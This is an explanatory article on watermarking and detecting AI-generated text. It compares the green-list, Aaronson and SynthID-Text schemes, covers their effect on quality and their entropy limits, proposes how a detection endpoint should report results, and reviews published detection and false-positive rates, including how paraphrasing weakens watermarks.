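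The false-alarm figures assume that each token is like a separate coin toss, but real text doesn't quite behave like that. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that names him thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coin toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated pair only once. That may not be enough. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found in large-scale tests that earlier thresholds produced far more false positives than the theory predicted, at least when the target rate was very low. By chance, a key can also colour a lot of common phrases green. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, dealt with this by trying 50 keys on unmarked text, keeping the one whose results were closest to chance, and then checking its false positive rate on 1.5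 million Wikipedia documents. A provider could do the same before launching an endpoint.

### Aaronson's keyed draw

Aaronson developed a different scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi. The game plays the same as with dice, but someone who knows pi can later tell from the moves where the rolls came from.

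In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson describes the easy case, in which several tokens are equally probable. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the largest number. To anyone without the key, the choice looks random.

Probabilities usually differ, and this rule would then pick unlikely words far too often. The general rule, which Sander and colleagues set out in full, gives each token a keyed number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Here is how it might go in the weather example:

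| Token | Probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

"Overcast" wins. "Cloudy" has a larger keyed number, but not by enough to make up for its low probability.

Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. This is because the token with the largest R^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(R) ÷ p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random, p times a minute on average. If the bus for "grey" comes ten times as often as the bus for "cloudy", it is ten times as likely to arrive first.

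The detector recomputes R, the keyed number, for each token and adds up −ln(1−R). "Overcast", with an R of 0.9, contributes −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Text written without the key averages 1 per token, so an unmarked 400-token essay scores about 400, give or take 20. Marked text scores higher because the watermark favors tokens with large R. The scores of unmarked text follow a gamma distribution, so a provider can calculate the threshold for any false positive rate.

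A reader of Aaronson's blog asked how the detector can work without the prompt, since the prompt affects every probability. Aaronson replied in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that this was the main technical problem his scheme solved. The keyed numbers, like the green list, depend only on the key and the words in the text, so the detector doesn't need the probabilities.

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. But under this scheme, the model writes the same answer every time it gets the same key and prompt, so a user who asks for another version gets the first one again. The model can also fall into a loop when a phrase recurs, because the same preceding words produce the same keyed numbers. TextSeal reduces both problems by switching at random between two keys.

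### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's watermarking method, SynthID-Text, runs a knockout tournament for every token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Gemini uses it, and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it.

The software first uses the key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each round. In Raschka's three-round example, "grey" has 101, "overcast" 010, "gloomy" 001 and "cloudy" 100. The software then draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities. Likely words can enter several times, and "grey" gets four of the eight places.

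In each match, the word with the higher digit for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The first round goes like this:

- "Cloudy" and "grey" both have a 1, and "cloudy" wins the toss.
- "Grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0.
- "Gloomy" and "overcast" both have a 0, and "overcast" wins the toss.
- "Grey" plays itself, so "grey" goes through.

In the second round, "grey" beats "cloudy" by a coin toss, and "overcast" beats the other "grey" 1 to 0. "Grey" then beats "overcast" 1 to 0 in the final, so the model writes "grey".

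Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion entrants for every token, but the software can calculate the effect of each round directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula:

new probability = old probability × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's digit for the round, and r is the combined probability of all the tokens whose digit is 1. In the first round above, "grey" and "cloudy" have a 1, so r is 0.55. "Grey" rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 1.45 = 0.725, and "overcast" falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135.

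The formula also shows why the tournament doesn't favour any word on average. Each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g and r both average one half over all possible keys, and the multiplier averages 1. Every round uses fresh digits, so this holds for any number of rounds. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) relies on the same result for its multi-round design.

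The detector checks a text by computing the digits for each token and averaging them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones because one or two tokens already hold most of the probability, so the digits have little effect on which token is chosen.

Researchers disagree about whether SynthID-Text beats Aaronson's scheme. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text recognised more texts of the same length, especially when the model had little freedom in choosing words. Sander and colleagues found the opposite, as did Fernandez and colleagues when they drew tokens in the ordinary way. Each company's watermark won in its own tests. Different scoring methods probably explain part of the disagreement. The Google team used a scoring program trained on marked and unmarked text. Sander and colleagues rejected that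 program because it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate and may not carry over to new kinds of text, so they scored SynthID-Text with a simpler test and used 10 rounds. An endpoint that has to state its false positive rate has some reason to prefer the simpler kind of scoring.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, harshly criticized Claude's watermark. A commenter on Aaronson's post quotes him saying he doesn't see how a company can encode a signal in the choice of words "without affecting the meaning of the prose". Aaronson answers that the model has only probabilities until a word is drawn, so there is no original text for the watermark to spoil, and a word drawn using a key is as good as one drawn any other way.

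Aaronson is right about his own scheme and SynthID-Text, but Gruber's worry does apply to the green list. Suppose a model would write one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the watermark lowers the first word's share to about 65%, averaged over keys, and the second word appears more often. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the text more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found this trade-off in their tests, where they measured the distortion by perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability.

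For the other two schemes, "no loss of quality" means only that the watermark preserves certain probabilities. In the weakest version, each token keeps its original probability, averaged over keys. Aaronson's basic scheme meets this standard but still gives every user who types the same prompt the same answer. In a stronger version, each whole response keeps its original probability. SynthID-Text achieves this by switching the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already appeared in that order in the same response, which also prevents loops. Even then, different answers to one prompt are somewhat more alike than without the watermark. Google could reduce this similarity by also remembering word sequences from earlier responses, but that would weaken the mark. SynthID-Text also has a setting with more than two words in each match, which strengthens the mark but does reduce quality.

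Google also tested the watermark on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then comparing the ratings on about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02. Both differences slightly favoured the watermark but were well within chance. The figures include only people who clicked a thumb, and few of them would have noticed if Gemini's second answer resembled its first. But any noticeable damage to the writing should have shown up in a test this large.

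Dathathri and colleagues had raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. The raters found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Sander and colleagues had raters compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. The raters preferred the TextSeal version 643 times and the plain version 620 times, and rated the other 4,737 pairs as ties. The only sign of lower quality was in code, where the model's average score on two programming tests fell by about two points with the watermark. Some of the failed programs had left out a line that loads a standard library. The drop may be random variation, since it was no larger than the differences the team saw when it changed only the key or the random seed.

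### Facts, code and proofreading

If the model has no choice about the next word, a watermark can't affect it. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, makes this point in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all tokens)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and about 1.1 for the four weather words. In Aaronson's scheme, a draw among those four words adds about 0.9 to the expected score, on top of the 1 that any token would get. A token with a probability of 99.9% adds less than 0.01.

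The detector needs much more text when entropy is low, because each token adds less to the score. If the tokens in an essay add 0.2 each on average, a typical score reaches four standard deviations above chance at about 400 tokens. If they add half as much, 0.1, it takes four times as many tokens, or about 1,600.

Every's illustrated explainer, *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, shows marked and unmarked versions of a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in the unmarked one. Seven or more would match by chance about once in 28 tries, so this is weak evidence of a watermark. A simple detector does even worse because it doesn't know which eight words to look at. If it counts all 55, and half of the other 47 match by luck, the z-score is only 0.8, and about one unmarked paragraph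 in five would score that high.

One remedy is to give more weight to positions where the model probably had a choice. TextSeal's detector uses a second language model to estimate where those positions are. In one test, the chance of a false alarm for a typical marked text fell from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million with a very small second model, and to 1 in 160 million with the full model that had written the text. However, the provider has to run a language model for every check.

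A model has little choice of next word when it states a fact. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". The model has even less choice when it repeats text it has memorised. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' failed cases, the model reproduced a quotation from an Australian sports report almost word for word, and the z-score was −1.1, slightly below what chance would produce.

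Code is more controversial. Aaronson thinks most of it has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names, spacing, and whether to write a+b or b+a. A commenter called VZ replied that many projects use tools that standardise spacing, and that models copy the conventions of the surrounding code. The evidence so far supports VZ's view. SynthID-Text did poorly on code, and Fernandez and colleagues found that most watermarks did.

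They also found that small models left stronger watermarks in code than large ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. Watermark signals may therefore get weaker as models improve.

Proofread text carries only a weak watermark. If a student asks Claude to correct only her grammar and punctuation, nearly every word in the reply is hers, and the model has no real alternatives when it copies them. Only the few corrections can carry the mark. A watermark therefore largely avoids the false matches that corrected essays and recited texts, such as the Gettysburg Address, cause in a log.

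### Whose key is it?

A watermark can show which provider's model wrote a text because each provider uses its own key. If the watermark in a text matches Anthropic's key, the text probably came from Claude. A provider could also give each of its models a separate key.

Every extra key adds another chance of a false alarm. If a provider has 20 models and tests each key at a false positive rate of 1%, it could wrongly flag up to 18% of human texts. To keep the overall rate at 1%, it has to test each key at about 0.05%. For a text in which 65% of the tokens are green, this raises the length needed from about 60 tokens to only about 120.

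*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) suggests another way to avoid the problem. Some tokens carry a shared mark that shows only that the text has a watermark, and the rest show which key the provider used. The limit on false alarms no longer depends on the number of keys.

A provider can also encode a message in its choice of key. With 1,024 keys, the choice carries ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *Three Bricks* studied watermarks that hide binary messages like this, and *MirrorMark* (2026) builds them on Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text. The message could name the model's version or give a rough date. Brian Slesinsky, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that a provider that changed its key regularly could tell roughly when a text was generated. Aaronson agreed that a watermark could include the model and "maybe a few bits of additional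 information", and called a timestamp an interesting idea. A provider that changed its key monthly would need only 120 keys for ten years. The teacher could then learn the month in which the essay was generated, but not the day.

The message could also identify the user. Suppose OpenAI gave each of its 1.2 billion weekly users a key and wanted an overall false positive rate of 1%. By the same arithmetic, identifying the user from a text with a 65% green share would take only about 500 tokens, or a page and a half of double-spaced typing. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. That appears to be a company decision, not a technical limit, so users have to trust Anthropic to stick to it.

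### What a watermark saves, and what it can't recover

A watermark also covers text from conversations that were deleted or never stored, which a log misses. TextSeal's basic watermark test takes 0.007 milliseconds per token, or about 3 milliseconds for the teacher's essay, regardless of how much text the model has written for other people.

Aaronson preferred a watermark to a database of everything GPT had written, partly for privacy reasons. He asked how OpenAI could say whether GPT had produced a given text without potentially revealing how other people were using GPT. He still thought a database might be necessary in high-stakes cases, such as those involving the police.

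A provider that logs its model's output can match a distinctive piece of code or a factual passage even if it carries hardly any watermark. The provider can also search old records with better software as it becomes available. But a watermark is fixed when the model writes the text, and thorough rewriting removes it.

A watermark also has to be in place before the model writes the text. If a student saved an essay from a model that had no watermark at the time, no key can be used to detect one in it. Fernandez and colleagues studied the closest alternative to marking a text afterwards, having a model paraphrase it with the watermark switched on. A publisher can use this to mark its own books, but it marks only the new version, so the student's saved essay would stay unmarked.

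## What should the endpoint report?

A log search or a watermark test produces a number, which means little to a teacher checking an essay. The provider has to decide what to show her instead of the number or alongside it.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, sketched an answer. They argue that the law should require a free detection tool from anyone who releases a model to the public. They based the tool's reply on the reports that schools already get from Turnitin, a plagiarism checker:

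- For a very short text, the tool may return nothing, because confidence would be low.
- For a short text, it returns a probability that the model generated it, with a confidence interval.
- For a longer text, it marks the segments whose probability is above a threshold, again with intervals.
- If a model's small suggestions run through a document, it treats the document as human-written when they are sparse and as AI-generated when they are dense.

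The team offered this only as a basis for discussion. Most of it is sound, but the probability is much harder to supply than it seems.

### Yes, no and "cannot tell"

The simplest reply, yes or no, is easy to read but doesn't show whether a text barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that current detectors already compute a score, which their public interfaces then reduce to a verdict.

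This loss matters most to people who check many texts. Suppose a researcher suspects that one model wrote forty complaints about a candidate, and each complaint gets a watermark z-score of 1. About one unmarked text in six scores that high, so the endpoint returns "no" for all forty. If it reported the scores instead, the researcher could add them up and divide by the square root of their number. The combined score would be 40 ÷ √40, or about 6.3, which unmarked texts would reach by chance less than once in a billion tries, provided the complaints don't share stock phrases.

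Scores also help people reword a text bit by bit until it passes, so a provider may reasonably show scores to fewer people than it shows the verdict. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, encourages providers to consider offering different levels of detail, though its stated reason is to avoid confusing the public.

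A yes-or-no reply also gives the endpoint no way to report uncertainty. The detector that Google released for SynthID-Text uses two thresholds to give one of three answers: watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain. A score between the thresholds counts as uncertain.

For short texts, "too short to test" is a far more useful answer than "no", because the provider can often work out in advance that the test will miss the watermark. If each token in a 50-token marked text has a 65% chance of being green, fewer than one such text in fifty will have the 40 green tokens needed to reach a threshold of z = 4. The endpoint would therefore almost certainly answer "no" whoever wrote the text.

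### A score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Suppose the endpoint searches a log for an essay and reports a similarity score of 0.9. The score only measures how close the essay is to the nearest entry, and what counts as close depends on the software and the kind of text. Many readers will mistake it for a 90% chance that the model wrote the essay.

*Watermarks Without Verification* uses embeddings to compare pairs of unwatermarked answers to the same question. Two models each answered about 500 open-ended questions twice, and the average similarity within a pair was 0.945 for one model and 0.928 for the other. An essay that scores 0.93 may therefore be no closer to its match than two separate answers to the same question are to each other.

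*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found much the same with longer texts. Each model wrote 30 reviews of each of 58 academic papers. A model's reviews of the same paper were never identical, but their average similarity was between 0.91 and 0.97. Reviews by different models were also very similar. A similarity score of 0.9 could therefore come from an answer that another user received, and the essay might come from another company's model.

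The significance level of a watermark test is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a person wrote the text. At a significance level of 1 in 90,000, about ten of 900,000 human-written posts will reach the score by luck. If the model wrote only ten posts that reach it, about half of the posts that score that high were written by people.

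What the teacher needs as well is the base rate, the share of the texts she checks that really come from the model. With a detection rate *d*, a false positive rate *f* and a base rate *p*:

chance that a positive is right = *d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here are the results for 100,000 texts, with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate:

| Base rate | Model's texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Positives that are right |
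|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 999 | 7% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But when the model wrote few of the texts, false matches can outnumber correct ones, even if the detector wrongly matches only a small share of the other texts.

### Should the endpoint give a probability?

If an endpoint follows Knott and colleagues and reports "a 90% probability", it has to assume a base rate, and the provider has no good way of knowing the right one. A teacher marking unsupervised homework and a moderator on a quiet gardening forum might paste in the same 400 tokens, but they should come to different conclusions because their base rates differ.

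A confidence interval doesn't fix this. Suppose the provider's detector flagged ten of 1,000 human-written texts. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. At a base rate of one in ten, the chance that a positive is correct would then be between 83% and 95%. At a base rate of one in a hundred, the chance is about 45%, far outside that interval.

The provider could instead report how much the result should change the reader's mind. At the rates in the table, a positive is 80 times as common among the model's texts as among other texts, so it multiplies the odds by 80. A teacher who starts with odds of 1 to 9 ends with odds of 80 to 9, or about 90%. Few teachers think in odds, so two worked cases in plain words, one with a high base rate and one with a low one, would probably serve them better. The provider could test different wordings on ordinary users, and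 the European Commission's code suggests panel studies for this.

Each of these formats needs error rates measured on texts like the one submitted. In September 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification* found that no provider had disclosed how it calibrates its detector or how often the detector errs across its whole user base. OpenAI's October figures for psychology passages begin to fill this gap.

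### Highlighted passages

Highlighting helps an editor see which paragraphs to check for invented facts. The code lets providers report both how much of a text their system generated and which parts.

Every passage tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so the provider needs a stricter threshold for each passage and will miss more of the model's writing. The edges of a highlighted passage will also be imprecise, because a watermark test needs many tokens and can't identify a single sentence.

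Knott and colleagues don't say where "sparse" ends and "dense" begins for scattered suggestions. An endpoint that reported a proportion wouldn't need a cutoff, and each school or newspaper could apply its own rule.

### When did the model write it?

An endpoint that searches a log can return the date of a matching answer, as Exnur0 suggested, but that answer may be another user's. If thirty classmates asked the same question, the log may hold thirty close matches from different evenings. The endpoint should therefore report the number of close matches and the range of their dates, not just the date of the best match.

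Dates are probably most useful for clearing people suspected of using AI. If someone pasted a 2019 article into a chatbot last week and asked it to fix the commas, the article could match the log entry, but the dates would show that the article came first. A teacher might also ask the chatbot to correct a student's essay before checking it with the endpoint. The log would then contain a nearly perfect match, dated after the student handed the essay in.

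This defence needs independent evidence of when the human text existed, such as a publication date or a document's version history. If a student drafts an essay on 3 November and has the model correct it on the 12th, the log shows only the later date. An entry older than the essay doesn't prove copying either, because another student's question may have produced a similar answer.

A watermark carries no date by default, but if the provider uses a key for only one model, text watermarked with that key can't be older than the model. To date the text more precisely, the provider has to change its keys on a schedule or encode a timestamp in the watermark, as *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) describes.

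Che, Du and Gao (2026) argue in *TimeMark* that dates encoded in a text aren't good enough for a court, which might have to decide which of two people with similar proposals generated theirs first. The detector makes some errors when recovering a date, and longer encoded messages are harder to recover. The provider also controls the encoding, so it could give a text any date.

Their remedy is to change the key in every time window, perhaps every minute, and to compute each key by hashing the one before. Nobody can reverse a hash, so a provider that holds only today's key can't work out yesterday's and backdate a text. Tamper-resistant hardware would hold the keys under a regulator's supervision. But anyone who extracted today's key could hash it to get tomorrow's and postdate a text. Preventing this, or stopping a provider from secretly keeping an old key, depends on the hardware and the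 auditors.

Reporting a more precise date also requires a longer text, because the detector has more keys to try. If 65% of the text's tokens are green and the overall false positive rate is 1%, the green-list test needs about 180 tokens to try one key for each day of a year, and about 340 to try one for each minute.

### Why the date should be vague

An exact time can expose the person who used the model. Suppose someone at a company of 500 people uses a chatbot to write an anonymous complaint, and the company runs the complaint through the endpoint. If each employee sends 26 messages in a working week, about the average for ChatGPT users in mid-2025, the staff send around five a minute. If the endpoint returns "Tuesday, 14:03", the company can use its network records to narrow the suspects to a handful, whereas the week alone would rule out almost no one.

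Reporting the week of the matching output is precise enough for many purposes, such as checking whether it was generated during the two weeks students had to write an essay.

The provider has to apply the same limit to searches, so the endpoint should accept only whole weeks there too. If users could search the log over any period, someone could search half a year, then half of whichever half contained the match, and so on, narrowing a year down to a minute in about twenty searches.

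### Produced, edited or passed through

Even a correct match with a correct date doesn't show what the model did. A model produces a text when it chooses the words in answer to a request. It edits a text when it changes someone else's words, and it passes a text through when it returns the words more or less as they were. This is roughly what each method would find if the user handed in the model's reply unchanged:

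| Request to the model | Log of outputs | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Write an essay on the First World War | Match | Strong |
| Translate my essay from Portuguese | Match | Strong |
| Rewrite my draft thoroughly | Match | Fairly strong |
| Correct my commas | Match | Weak or absent |
| Put my text into a table | Match | Weak or absent |

A log of outputs can't tell these apart. A watermark does better at the bottom of the table, but it can't distinguish writing from translation or, as Anthropic acknowledges, from heavy editing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI signature to their own press releases just by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translation but much smaller for light corrections or formatting.

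A log could distinguish all five cases if it also included the user's request, because the provider could then see how much of the output was already in the request. Under the European Commission's code, however, providers should limit these logs to output data. A provider might instead measure the overlap while the model answers and store only the percentage of words that came from the user, such as 96%. Whether that percentage counts as output data is debatable.

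According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the EU duty to mark text doesn't cover AI translations or standard editing that leaves the meaning unchanged. Claude marks translations anyway, so a translation can test positive even though the law didn't require a mark. Unless the provider has separate evidence of the model's role, the endpoint should report "processed by" rather than "written by".

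Negative results need equally careful wording. Suppose that, of 1,000 essays, the endpoint's model wrote 100, other companies' models wrote 200 and students wrote 700. At the same error rates, 911 essays test negative. The endpoint's model wrote 20 of these and the other models wrote 198, so nearly a quarter of the negatives are AI-written. The screen should therefore show "no match found", never "human-written", followed by the models and dates that the search covered.

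### A result that others can check

If the teacher wants to show the result to an exam board, a screenshot won't prove much, because anyone can edit a web page in the browser before capturing it. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Provenance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) demonstrates this with a doctored ChatGPT exchange.

A digital signature solves the problem. The provider signs the result with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the result came from the provider and hasn't been changed since. The code requires providers that adopt it to offer the signed result as a download on request, with at least a hash of the submitted text, a web address or other identifier for the detector, and a timestamp.

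The hash ties the result to one exact text. The exam board can hash its own copy of the essay and see whether the two hashes match. This matters because the code also requires providers to delete the text straight after the check, so the board can't ask the provider later what the teacher pasted in. Even a stray space changes the hash, so the teacher should keep an exact copy of the text she submitted.

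The timestamp records when the provider ran the check. If the model wrote the essay in September and the teacher checks it on 16 November, the signed result carries the November date. That date proves that the text existed by then, but it doesn't show when anyone created it. Che and colleagues similarly note that if someone saves a model's answer in a document and has it timestamped, the stamp only shows when they made or registered the document.

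A valid signature doesn't make the result correct. A suspicious teacher could also test extracts until one came back positive, then show the board only that one. The board should insist on a check of the whole essay.

### A sample response

The reply below is an invented example for the teacher's 300-word essay. The imaginary provider, Example AI, uses both a log and a watermark, and its combined check has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate at this length. A public page might show only the first five rows and put the rest behind a "details" button.

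| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Result | Likely processed by an Example AI model |
| What this means | If one in ten of the texts you check comes from our models, a positive result is right about 90% of the time. If one in a hundred does, it is right about 45% of the time. |
| Model's role | Unknown. The model may have written, translated or heavily edited this text. |
| Date of matching outputs | Week of 9 November 2026 |
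| Not covered | Other companies' models, and customers whose output we do not store |
| Length | 400 tokens, long enough to test |
| Watermark | Found. About one unmarked text in 1,500 scores this high. |
| Log search | Three close matches. The best has a similarity score of 0.91, which measures likeness and is not a probability. |
| Passages | Paragraphs 2 to 4, about 70% of the text |
| Time of this check | 16 November 2026, 09:12 UTC. This is not the date of the text. |
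| Hash of submitted text | 7b1e…c40a (SHA-256, shortened here) |
| Detector | Example AI text check, version 3.2 |
| Signature | Signed by Example AI. Download the signed result to verify it. |

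## How often is the answer wrong?

The sample response gave Example AI an invented detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI has reported similar figures for its own detector, but outsiders can't yet check them. Providers keep their detectors and keys under tight control, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Nearly all the independent evidence therefore comes from researchers who add a published watermark to a model that anyone can download, and their results vary a lot.

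### Unedited text

The SynthID-Text detector tested in *Watermarks Without Verification* missed about six in ten 200-token answers and did little better than chance on code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were the same, character for character, with the watermark on and off, so they contained no mark to detect. Most programs were also too short for the detector. Fewer than 1% of those written by Gemma-2-9B, one of the two models, reached 200 tokens.

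The same watermark did much better in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026). Three chat models answered questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. For each model and language, the team compared 500 watermarked texts with 500 unmarked ones, all 100 to 200 tokens long. They set one threshold per model, at a false positive rate of 1% across all languages combined.

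| Chat model | Average detection rate | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.2% | 42.2% |

The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of language. The two papers tested different models, which may explain part of the gap between their results. The strength of the watermark may explain some of the rest. In the language test, SynthID-Text altered the writing more than most other watermarks did, but in *Watermarks Without Verification* it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did.

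Chat training also lowers detection rates considerably. Versions of the same three models without chat training, which only continued a given sentence, had average detection rates above 99%. Nemecek and colleagues attribute the drop to higher entropy in the chat models' answers, but higher entropy normally strengthens a watermark. Chat training may instead have narrowed the models' choice of words, as Google's researchers have suggested it can. Many early papers tested models without chat training, so their near-perfect results are a poor guide to what a teacher would see.

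No language had the lowest detection rate with every watermark and model. With one watermark and one model, the detector recognised 82% of Hindi texts and only 17% of English ones. The gaps tended to follow language families, though, and were larger when a model often switched away from the language of the prompt.

A badly chosen threshold can make a working watermark look like a failed one. One combination of watermark and model had a detection rate of 0% in all 11 languages with a shared threshold, but 80% on average when each language had its own. Some of the unmarked texts used to set the shared threshold were in the wrong language and scored unusually high, which pushed the threshold up. A provider that serves many languages should probably set a separate threshold for each.

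The threshold may also explain the worst recent result. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested a toolkit version of SynthID-Text with a fixed threshold and counted scores close to it as "uncertain". Of 30 marked texts, 24 were rated uncertain. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 human texts (5.4%) that an unmarked model had paraphrased. With only 30 marked texts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 63% to 91%. Google's own detector may be better calibrated, but a provider could also set its threshold badly.

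Watermarks that carry a message, such as a date, need particular care. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) tested two older designs on unmarked text. One wrongly flagged 90–97% of it in most tests. The other, the timestamp-capable scheme from *Advancing Beyond Identification*, wrongly flagged about half of the 200-token texts in one set of tests and 73–87% of the 500-token ones. The paper promotes a rival design, so its authors had an interest in the result. A provider could prevent many of these false flags with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more marked texts.

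### What editing does

Changing one word can weaken the watermark evidence from the words after it, because a token's score also depends on the tokens before it. In SynthID-Text, it depends on the previous four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, each token has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of still providing evidence, since it and the four before it must all survive. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more of the watermark intact. Rijo reported a 17% detection rate for OpenAI's watermark after 25% of the words were changed.

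Paraphrasing changes far more. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested the green-list watermark on 1,000 marked passages of about 300 tokens, with a 1% false positive rate. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested 12 watermarks, including SynthID-Text, against 12 kinds of alteration. The SynthID-Text result below is from that paper, as quoted by Tamim and Khan.

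| Change to the text | Watermark | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine paraphrase | Green list | 99.8% | 55–81% |
| Five paraphrases in a row | Green list | 99.8% | Under 20% |
| Moderate paraphrase | SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 49.8% |

The first row gives a range because two models were used to paraphrase. A stronger paraphraser does more damage. In *Watermark under Fire*, one pass through ChatGPT brought every watermark below 30%. Earlier research reviewed in *Watermarks Without Verification* found that a watermark doesn't survive translation either.

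More recent watermarks haven't solved this. Milis, Sander and colleagues tested four versions of the green-list watermark and Aaronson's scheme, including a two-key version equivalent to TextSeal, in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). They used 1,000 answers averaging 360 tokens and a much stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. After a machine paraphrased the marked texts once, the detectors missed between 70% and 95% of them.

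Better detectors can recover some of the loss. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), the standard z-score test recognised 42% of texts after one paraphrase, at a 1% false positive rate. A new detector that analyses each text in separate windows recognised 84%. A provider could adopt a detector like this without changing how its model writes, and use it on texts already in circulation.

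Mixing in human text also makes a mark harder to detect. In the earlier example, each token in a 200-token passage has a 65% chance of being green. If the passage is tested alone, a green-list test with a 1% false positive rate would detect it about 98% of the time. If a student puts the passage in an otherwise human-written 1,000-token essay and the provider tests only the whole essay, the detection rate falls to about 33%. If the provider instead tests five 200-token sections, each at a stricter false positive rate of 0.2%, the detection rate is about 92%, as long as the passage fills exactly one section. This is why TextSeal searches for marked passages of different lengths and positions.

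The most common kind of mixed text may be a draft that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that published error rates for such text are scarce. A provider's stated false positive rate doesn't cover these drafts, because it describes text with no watermark.

### Will detection stop working as AI writes better?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as AI and human text become more alike, any detector will find it harder to tell them apart. They measure the difference by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a model will produce a text in the set and the probability that a person will. TV is 0 if the model and the person are equally likely to produce each text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

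Suppose there were only two ways to begin an essay. A model picks the first 60% of the time, and people pick it 40% of the time. The TV is 0.2. If a detector flags every essay with the first beginning, it catches 60% of the model's essays and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones. No detector can do better than this limit:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

To recognise 90% of AI texts with a 1% false positive rate, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also derive a limit on the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one:

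AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5. With a TV of 0.2, even the best detector can't exceed 0.68. The team found signs that TV shrinks as models get larger. But TV is very hard to measure on real text, and their evidence comes from toy data and estimates for GPT-2, a 2019 model.

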